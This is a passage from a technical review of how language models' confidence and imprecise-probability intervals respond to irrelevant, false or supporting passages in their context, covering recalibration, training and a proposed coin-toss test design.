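| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | .92, .88 | .84, .82 | .85, .94 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | .92, .89 | .35, .30 | .51, .48 |

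Confidence fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The fall was statistically significant for token probability, marginally significant for stated confidence and not significant for sampling. Each measure of confidence was tested on only six pairs of model and question set. Accuracy usually fell as well. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of the science questions correctly without evidence and 53% with irrelevant evidence, so some loss of confidence was warranted, even though irrelevant evidence should not have affected its accuracy or its confidence.

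The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The model had to give its best guess "based on the evidence" and, for stated confidence, the probability that the guess was correct based on the given evidence. If the evidence is irrelevant to the question, a low probability is a reasonable answer, whatever the model learned in training.

The readouts could also disagree. When Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash irrelevant evidence for TriviaQA questions, its stated confidence fell from .91 to .45, while its token probability stayed at .88. When the evidence contained the correct answer, the model's stated confidence was .98 if the source was reputable and .82 if it was an anonymous post or a private individual, but its token probabilities were .94 and .96 respectively. An experimenter who saw only the token probabilities would have concluded that the model ignored the reliability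 of its sources.

Text from an unrelated field, such as a mathematics solution beside a science question, disturbed the models less than an explanation of some other scientific fact, which is harder to recognise as irrelevant because its topic is closer to the question's.

### Irrelevant passages that raised confidence

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) found the opposite effect. The researchers took prompts that contained a correct passage and added two more, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to be irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for an answer and a percentage confidence. Average stated confidence was higher with irrelevant or related but unhelpful passages added than with the correct passage alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat more text as a sign of certainty,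 even if none of the added text helps.

Contradictory passages barely changed the models' average confidence, although it should have fallen. Since the models also gave more wrong answers, their calibration became much worse. With the correct passage alone, Llama's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was .093. With two irrelevant passages, it was about .16. With two contradictory passages, it was between .45 and .53, depending on where in the prompt the correct passage appeared.

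Kim and colleagues also found that confidence held steady when they mixed contradictory sentences with correct ones. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions was .943 with the correct explanation and .945 after they added half as many false sentences. The steady confidence did little harm in their experiment because accuracy stayed at about 84%. The proportion of false text may explain why their results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues added no more false sentences than there were true ones, whereas Liu and colleagues added two false passages to every correct one, and each argued for a specific wrong answer.

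### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments on irrelevant text differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Compared with | Main readout | Instructions | Confidence after irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues | No document | Spread of sampled answers | Use the document or memory, in at most 10 tokens | Usually higher, but lower by predictive entropy on TriviaQA |
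| Kim and colleagues | No evidence | Stated, token and sampled | Answer based on the evidence | Usually lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Correct passage alone | Stated | Reason first, then give an answer and a percentage | Higher |

The results of Kim and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are compatible because the models start with different evidence. Irrelevant text lowers confidence when the model has nothing else, perhaps because the model has been told to rely on evidence that doesn't help. When the model also has the correct passage, it already has its answer, and irrelevant passages raise its confidence, perhaps by making the correct one stand out. Irrelevant text would not change a Bayesian's confidence in either setting.

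The conflict between Soudani and colleagues and Kim and colleagues is more direct, since both compared irrelevant text with no text. They partly agree on TriviaQA, the only question set they share. Llama2 and Mistral had higher predictive entropy there after a random passage, and GPT-3.5 was less confident by all three readouts. The conflict comes mainly from Soudani and colleagues' results on PopQA and Natural Questions, which Kim and colleagues didn't use. The limit on answer length and the instruction that the model must answer could each have lowered predictive entropy on those two sets. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that the text before an answer can greatly change the answer's token score even when that text adds no evidence.

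The irrelevant passages also differed. Random passages from a large collection will seldom resemble the question, whereas an explanation from the same set of science questions often will. This difference might explain why confidence fell less in one study, but not why it rose.

To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give one model the same questions and instructions in four conditions: with no document, an irrelevant document, the right document, and both documents together. They would then measure the model's stated and implicit uncertainty in each condition. None of the three studies did this. Their models are also small or several generations old, so the direction of the effect in current models is still unknown.

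### False documents and confident errors

A false document tests how much a model relies on its context. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden when asked who was president of the United States. When a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election was added to the context, the model named Oliver Trump, and its raw scores for the first word of the answer were higher than before.

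For a larger test, they took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. With the correct passage, the models answered most questions right nearly every time. With the false passage, the share of right answers clustered near zero, so the models were consistently wrong instead of alternating between answers based on the passage and answers based on what they had learned in training.

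Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it read the false passage. Its uncertainty on these stayed low even though its answers were now wrong. Its uncertainty fell on questions where a correct passage had changed its answers from mostly wrong to mostly right.

They call the quantity they measured "epistemic uncertainty", but it isn't uncertainty about a source that more data could remove. They computed it from the raw scores $a_k$ of the $K$ highest-scoring tokens:

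$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Higher raw scores count as more evidence and so as less uncertainty. However, adding the same amount to every score changes the uncertainty measure without changing the model's probabilities. If ten tokens have an average score of 19, adding 5 to each score lowers the measure from 0.05 to 0.04. The finding that false passages produced consistently wrong answers doesn't depend on this measure and is the stronger evidence.

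A reader can also be right to trust a document that turns out to be false. Suppose a reader correctly thinks there is an 80% chance that Reuter grew up in Salzburg and divides the rest equally among the other three towns. The reader then finds an entry for Linz in a reference work that gives the right town 97% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time. The probability of Linz should rise from 7% to 87%, and entropy should fall from 1.04 bits to 0.64. If the entry is one of the rare mistakes, the reader will be confident in the wrong town despite having updated correctly.

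The results of Zhou and colleagues establish that low uncertainty does not protect a model against a false document. They rewrote the passages without telling the models how reliable the source was, so the results do not establish how much the models should have resisted.

False reasoning can be as persuasive as false facts. When Kim and colleagues supplied wrong worked solutions to mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from .74 to .93 and its token probability from .22 to .74, while its accuracy dropped from about 8–10% to under 3%. GPT-4o was more resistant. Its stated confidence fell from .92 to .88, and its token probability barely changed. GPT-4o stated less confidence after false evidence on all three question sets. This decrease disappeared in the average over both models because GPT-3.5's large increase on mathematics cancelled the decreases elsewhere.

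When given only false passages, Llama-3.1-8B tended to state more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Liu and colleagues found an AUROC of .416 for its stated confidence in this setting, where random scores would give .5. With only irrelevant passages, the AUROC was .738, so the model's stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

### Recalibrating with the document's support

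Soudani and colleagues turned their axioms into a correction that leaves the model unchanged. It multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on whether the two answers agree ($E$) and on how well the document supports the answer given without it ($R_1$) and the answer given with it ($R_2$). Each term runs from 0 to 1. In the version that worked best, a separate fact-checking model called MiniCheck supplied $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the corrected score was

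$$U_{\text{new}}=(1.20-0.05\,E-0.05\,R_1-0.90\,R_2)\,U$$

For Llama2 with passages from a standard search method, the correction improved semantic entropy's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | .675 | .759 |
| TriviaQA | .734 | .798 |
| PopQA | .638 | .725 |

Predictive entropy gained less, between .027 and .050. The weights show that almost all of the correction comes from the document's support for the final answer, and the axioms seem to matter less. On Natural Questions, AUROC improved even though predictive entropy rose in fewer of the cases where the model kept a wrong answer (37%, down from 48%).

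The correction also inherits the assumption that documents are true. If a false document fully supports the model's answer, and that answer is the same as before, then the document fully supports both the old and new answers, so the factor is at most 0.20. The correction then removes at least 80% of the measured uncertainty about a wrong answer.

### Training on noisy passages

Liu and colleagues instead trained models to assess the passages before stating a confidence. Under their rules, a model should ignore irrelevant passages and rely on memory if the passages contradict each other or none of them helps. Each model produced 16 responses to each training question. In each response, it judged every passage, then gave an answer and a percentage confidence. The researchers kept responses that judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and gave high confidence to right answers or low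 confidence to wrong ones. They trained the models on 1,945 of these responses. The table gives the average calibration error on four question sets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the rules | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .411 | .314 | .266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .366 | .323 | .264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | .407 | .373 | .311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | .437 | .388 | .344 |

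Just adding the rules to the prompt achieved between a third and two thirds of the improvement. Training on the answers and percentages without the written judgements helped less and made calibration worse in both DeepSeek models. The full training also raised AUROC in every model, most in Llama (from .605 to .751). Its benefits carried over to passages from a real search engine, where Llama's calibration error fell from .472 to .193. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points in three models but fell by about five in Llama.

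The rule about contradictions is cruder than Bayes' rule. If two independent and equally reliable passages name Linz and one names Graz, the majority is evidence for Linz, but a reader who falls back on memory ignores it. In one example, three passages gave three different home planets for the father of Maggie, a character in *The Simpsons*. The untrained Llama model picked a wrong one with 80% confidence, while the trained model gave its answer 10%. If one of the passages must be right and nothing favours any of them, each planet should get a probability of one third. The trained model's confidence was much closer to that, but somewhat too low.

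These gains are in calibration and AUROC, so they don't show that irrelevant passages have stopped affecting the trained models. Testing this would require comparing a trained model's confidence on the same question with and without an irrelevant passage.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Output probabilities can look just as certain after a false passage, so Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. Their method uses uncertainty to select tokens from the answer, then combines the internal activity at those tokens into one input for the probe. The probes detected wrong answers better than the uncertainty scores alone, and they worked best on activity from the most uncertain tokens. A model's internal activity can therefore contain signs of an error that its overall uncertainty score does not reflect, but training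 a probe to find them requires answers already marked right or wrong.

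## Lower and upper probabilities from language models

Lower and upper probabilities could show whether a language model that answers 50% has balanced evidence or no evidence. Researchers have obtained these intervals by asking a model for them, by training several versions of a model and taking the range of their answers, and by building models that assign probability to sets of answers. Because these methods produce intervals in different ways, the interval widths may not respond to in-context evidence as a credal set would.

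### Asking the model for both bounds

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) list the candidate answers to a question and ask the model for the smallest plausible probability of each (the lower probability) and the largest defensible one (the upper probability). A program repeats the request if the lower probabilities total more than 1. In one of the paper's illustrations, the interval for an answer runs from about 0.1 to 0.4, a width of about 0.3. The researchers measure uncertainty about a whole question as 1 minus the total of the lower probabilities, which is an upper limit on the width for any group of answers.

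One experiment tested the effect of in-context evidence with puzzles in which GPT-5-mini had to work out the rule for transforming a string of letters. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then rotated the string by one position. Each letter in an example's answer also had a 25% chance of being lower case. As the number of solved examples in the prompt rose to 80, the model made fewer errors and its interval narrowed, but its ordinary stated uncertainty (1 minus its confidence in the answer) stayed high.

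Another experiment kept 80 examples in the prompt and raised the aleatoric uncertainty, the chance of a lower-case letter, from 0 to 50%. Interval width stayed roughly level, while ordinary stated uncertainty rose. The width therefore responded to what the model could still learn about the rule and hardly at all to the noise, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

The interval narrowed when it should have, but nobody calculated how wide it should have been after 10 or 80 examples. The prompt also grew longer with every example, and no condition matched its length using irrelevant text or repeated examples. Yang and colleagues also measured how much single probabilities varied across repeated runs of the model. That spread fell too, but only within a range of about 0.50 to 0.65.

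On ordinary questions, interval width was sometimes better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 200 questions from each of three datasets, its AUROC was .041 to .053 higher than that of stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between .004 lower and .013 higher for GPT-5.

A stated interval may reflect an imprecise belief or only a rough report of a precise one. The request for an interval can also be read as a question about which underlying rates are plausible. Someone with a single uniform prior over a coin's rate of heads gives heads on the next toss a probability of exactly 50%, but might still answer that any rate from 2.5% to 97.5% is plausible. That range would narrow with data even though this person has no credal set.

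Training a model to give intervals of the right width is unlikely to be easy. Rewarding accurate forecasts taught a model to state better single probabilities about drugs and genes, but Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) explain in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that the usual scoring rules are inadequate for forecasts given as sets, so a developer can't simply reuse the same reward for intervals.

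### The range across five versions of a model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compute their intervals from token probabilities. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a fixed model's behaviour, each with different settings and a different random resample of the same training questions. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The credal set consists of the five distributions and all their mixtures. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer.

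In one example, a passage describes Diwali, and the question asks what families make for it. The adapters gave the token "special" probabilities of 0.684, 0.029, 0.245, 0.925 and 0.938 as the start of the answer, so its interval was 0.029–0.938. The adapters differed mostly in whether they began the answer with a capital S. When the researchers generated whole answers and grouped those with the same meaning, the interval for "special food" and its equivalents was 0.776–1. The width fell from 0.909 to 0.224 without any new evidence. More than half of the remaining width came from answers the search never generated, because the method adds their probability to the upper bound. The answers it did generate had total probabilities between 0.776 and 0.872, a width of 0.096.

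The width therefore measures how much an answer depends on choices made in fine-tuning, which Manchingal and colleagues call "sensitivity to the chosen fits". For a fixed list of candidate answers, adding a sixth adapter could widen the interval but never narrow it. The interval also does not reflect any error that all the adapters have because they share a model.

In-context evidence can change this width, because every adapter reads the whole prompt. Manchingal and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by corrupting prompts, replacing the passage that contained the answer. On CoQA, a set of questions about short stories and articles, the system committed to an answer on 31–48% of questions with the right passage and on 4–8% with a corrupted one. Token intervals were also usually wider after corruption. Their average width distinguished corrupted prompts from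 intact ones with an AUROC of .786 to .876 on CoQA and .667 to .807 on TriviaQA. The entropy of the adapters' averaged predictions did about as well, at .797 to .837 and .683 to .817, so most of the signal came from having five adapters rather than from treating them as a credal set.

The comparison between a right passage and no passage is less encouraging. On TriviaQA, the passage made the system's best answer more accurate, but the system almost stopped committing to answers:

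| Model | Commits, no passage | Commits, right passage | Best answer correct, no passage | Best answer correct, right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 1.2% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.6% | 1.2% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 6.4% | 56% | 76% |

Manchingal and colleagues attribute this caution to formatting. One adapter copied the lower-case style of the training answers, while the others used capitals. With the passage, the search missed answers holding 78–80% of the probability, compared with 44–58% without it. This missing probability raised every upper bound, so a relevant passage made the system less able to commit to an answer, for reasons unrelated to the passage's content.

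A plausible false passage would be a harder test than a corrupted one, because if all five adapters gave the same false answer, the interval would be narrow and high.

### Probability for sets of answers

A *random-set* model can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Joe likes to play" and could end with "baseball" or "basketball". If the model puts all its probability on the pair and none on either word alone, each word has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. If it puts half on each word, the lower and upper probabilities are both 0.5. An ordinary model would report 0.5 for each word in both cases.

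The lower probability of an answer is the amount the model assigns to that answer alone. The upper probability adds the amounts assigned to all larger sets that contain it. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question where option B gets 0.1, option C gets 0.1 and the pair gets 0.8, so the interval for C is 0.1–0.9.

Mubashar and colleagues gave three existing models a new output layer that scores 8,000 groups of similar tokens as well as single tokens. After the same fine-tuning, the models answered multiple-choice science questions more accurately with this layer than with the ordinary one. Llama 2, for example, scored 89.6% instead of 83.2%. On CoQA, Llama 2's average width rose from 0.13 with ordinary prompts to 0.28 with what the researchers call incorrect context. They made those prompts by replacing the question and keeping the story,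 so the experiment doesn't test how the width changes when the same question comes with different evidence.

The training objective casts further doubt on what this width measures. During training, the target for each set is 1 if it contains the correct token and 0 if it doesn't. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the output for each set equals the probability that the set contains the correct token. If "baseball" and "basketball" are each correct half the time, the best outputs are 0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. That leaves $1-0.5-0.5=0$ for the pair itself, so the width is zero.

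The same calculation works for any set, so a network that met its training objective perfectly would have zero width for every prompt, however little evidence the prompt contained. Widths are positive only when the network's outputs do not add up as probabilities should. They may still be larger where the network has learned less, which would make them useful warnings, but the objective does not require this.

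### Tracing the width to words in the prompt

Achara and colleagues studied which parts of a prompt affect the width. They trained random-set classifiers from SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Their attribution method, Expected Gradients, gradually changes the numerical vectors for other prompts into those for the prompt under study, and scores each token based on how the width responds along the way.

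To check the scores, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked token's vector with zeros and compared the change in width with the average change for 20 randomly chosen tokens. They did this for 100 questions per model. Zeroing the highest-ranked token changed the width by 0.038 more than the random-token average in SmolLM3 and by 0.045 more in Llama 2, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

These are absolute changes, so a token that widens the interval counts as much as one that narrows it. The result shows that the width depends on particular words in the input, but not that relevant evidence narrows it. For example, a token could rank highly because it reveals the order of the options. The width also predicted wrong answers less well than a low probability for the chosen answer did, with AUROCs of .634 and .598 compared with .680 and .671.

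Part of the width comes from a correction that makes the outputs valid probabilities. On at least 95.8% of test questions, the amounts assigned to the sets totalled more than 1, so the program scaled them all down. In a worked example, raising the amount for option A from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the width for option C from 0.5 to 0.4, although the model's output for C hasn't changed.

Achara and colleagues found that a model narrowed its uncertainty on invented medical cases. Adding a test result that distinguished two possible diagnoses reduced the gap between its lower and upper probabilities by 0.48 to 0.63 in four pairs of prompts. But the researchers had trained the model on target probabilities for cases with and without such results, so it had learned when to narrow the gap. They also found that the test mentioned first always identified the labelled answer, so the model could succeed without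 interpreting the result.

They then built a better dataset and set conditions that a model had to meet before they would explain the widths of its intervals. A distinguishing result had to narrow the interval in at least 90% of pairs. An irrelevant detail, such as whether a visit took place in the morning or evening, could change the width by no more than 0.02 on average. No model they trained met all the conditions.

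### A test with four prompts

None of these studies tested for belief inertia or dilation. An experiment with coins could do so, because the correct responses are easy to calculate. A proposed design follows.

Three prompts concern a coin from a machine whose earlier coins landed heads 70% to 80% of the time. One adds eight tosses that agree with this record, another adds eight that conflict with it, and the third adds a passage about railway timetables. The model gives a lower and an upper probability for heads on the next toss. The remaining prompt concerns a fair coin that someone has tossed and hidden. It adds a truthful report that the coin landed heads if and only if $A$ occurred, where $A$ is an unrelated event of unknown probability $p$.

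The experimenter has to choose priors to get exact predictions. In the table, the single-prior Bayesian starts with a mean of 75%, weighted as four tosses. The credal set contains means from 70% to 80%, weighted as between one and eight tosses. For $A$, the single prior treats every value of $p$ as equally credible, while the credal set contains every value from 0 to 1.

| Text added to the prompt | Heads, single prior | Heads, credal set |
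|---|---|---|
| Machine's coin: nothing | 75% | 70–80% |
| Six heads in eight tosses | 75% | 72.5–77.5% |
| No heads in eight tosses | 25% | 8–40% |
| Passage about railway timetables | 75% | 70–80% |
| Fair coin: nothing | 50% | 50% |
| "Heads if and only if $A$" | 50% | 0–100% |

Under both theories, a model is wrong if its interval narrows after the passage about timetables. The theories differ on the conflicting tosses, which widen the credal interval but reduce the single-prior Bayesian's standard deviation for the coin's rate from 0.19 to 0.12, just as the agreeing tosses do.

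For the report about $A$, neither 50% nor 0–100% is a clear error, since philosophers still disagree about this case. The model's answer would show which theory it resembles. But a model that ignored the report would also answer 50%, so a follow-up prompt should add that $A$ occurred. A model that had used the report would then be certain of heads, whichever of the two answers it gave first, while a model that had ignored it would have no reason to change its answer.

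To test for dilation, the experimenter must also try the opposite report, "heads if and only if not $A$". In another version, the experimenter should tell the model that $A$ has a known chance of 50%. The probability of heads is then exactly 50% under both theories, so if the model's interval still widens, it is reacting to the form of the report and not to ignorance about $A$.

With a set of adapters, the experimenter can check that each adapter's probability for heads moves to the probability it assigned to $A$ beforehand. The adapters' interval can dilate only if some of them assign $A$ a probability above 50% and others assign it one below 50%.

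Testing for belief inertia requires a longer record of tosses. The prompt would state that nothing is known about a coin, then list 8, 64 or 512 tosses, half of them heads. Under Walley's model with $s=2$, the interval for the probability of heads should narrow with each longer list, to a width of 0.004 after 512 tosses. If the set of priors includes priors of every strength, the width should stay at 1. A model that always answers 0–100% may have ignored the tosses, so the experimenter should repeat the test with mostly heads and also ask for a single best estimate. If the estimate moves toward the observed share of heads but the interval stays at 0–100%, the model is behaving as belief inertia predicts.

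Rounding limits the precision of this test. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5%. A model that rounded like this could report an interval of 48.5–51.5% as just 50%, so the test could detect complete inertia but not small errors in how fast the interval narrows.

### The controls it needs

Shuffling the tosses should leave the interval unchanged. Some small models gave recent tosses much more weight than earlier ones, and an experimenter who used only one order might mistake this weighting for a response to conflict. The order of the questions about heads and tails should also vary, and the bounds for the two sides should be consistent.

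A second copy of the record should not narrow the interval further if the prompt labels it as a copy rather than as eight more tosses.

Each piece of evidence also needs a neutral passage for comparison, equal in length, placed in the same position and followed by the same question. The effect of the evidence is the difference between the model's probability interval after the evidence and its interval after the neutral passage.

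Finally, the experimenter should measure the model's probabilities in several ways. *Hearsay or Fact?* compares direct questions, direct questions with written reasoning, and requests for several candidate estimates, with or without weights. In this experiment, the measures should include the model's stated interval, its single stated probability, and its token probabilities for "heads" and "tails". The experimenter should also ask the model to divide 100% among ranges for the machine coin's rate of heads, which would keep uncertainty about the rate separate from the lower and upper probabilities of the next toss.

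Betting prices would help with the same ambiguity. After the report about $A$, the single-prior Bayesian would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads, and would sell it for the same price. A cautious person with the full credal set would pay nothing for the ticket and would sell it for no less than \$1. Yang and colleagues used a betting prompt, but it requires the buying prices for all answers to total \$1, which forces the model to give a single distribution. A prompt for this test would have to drop that requirement and include a selling price.
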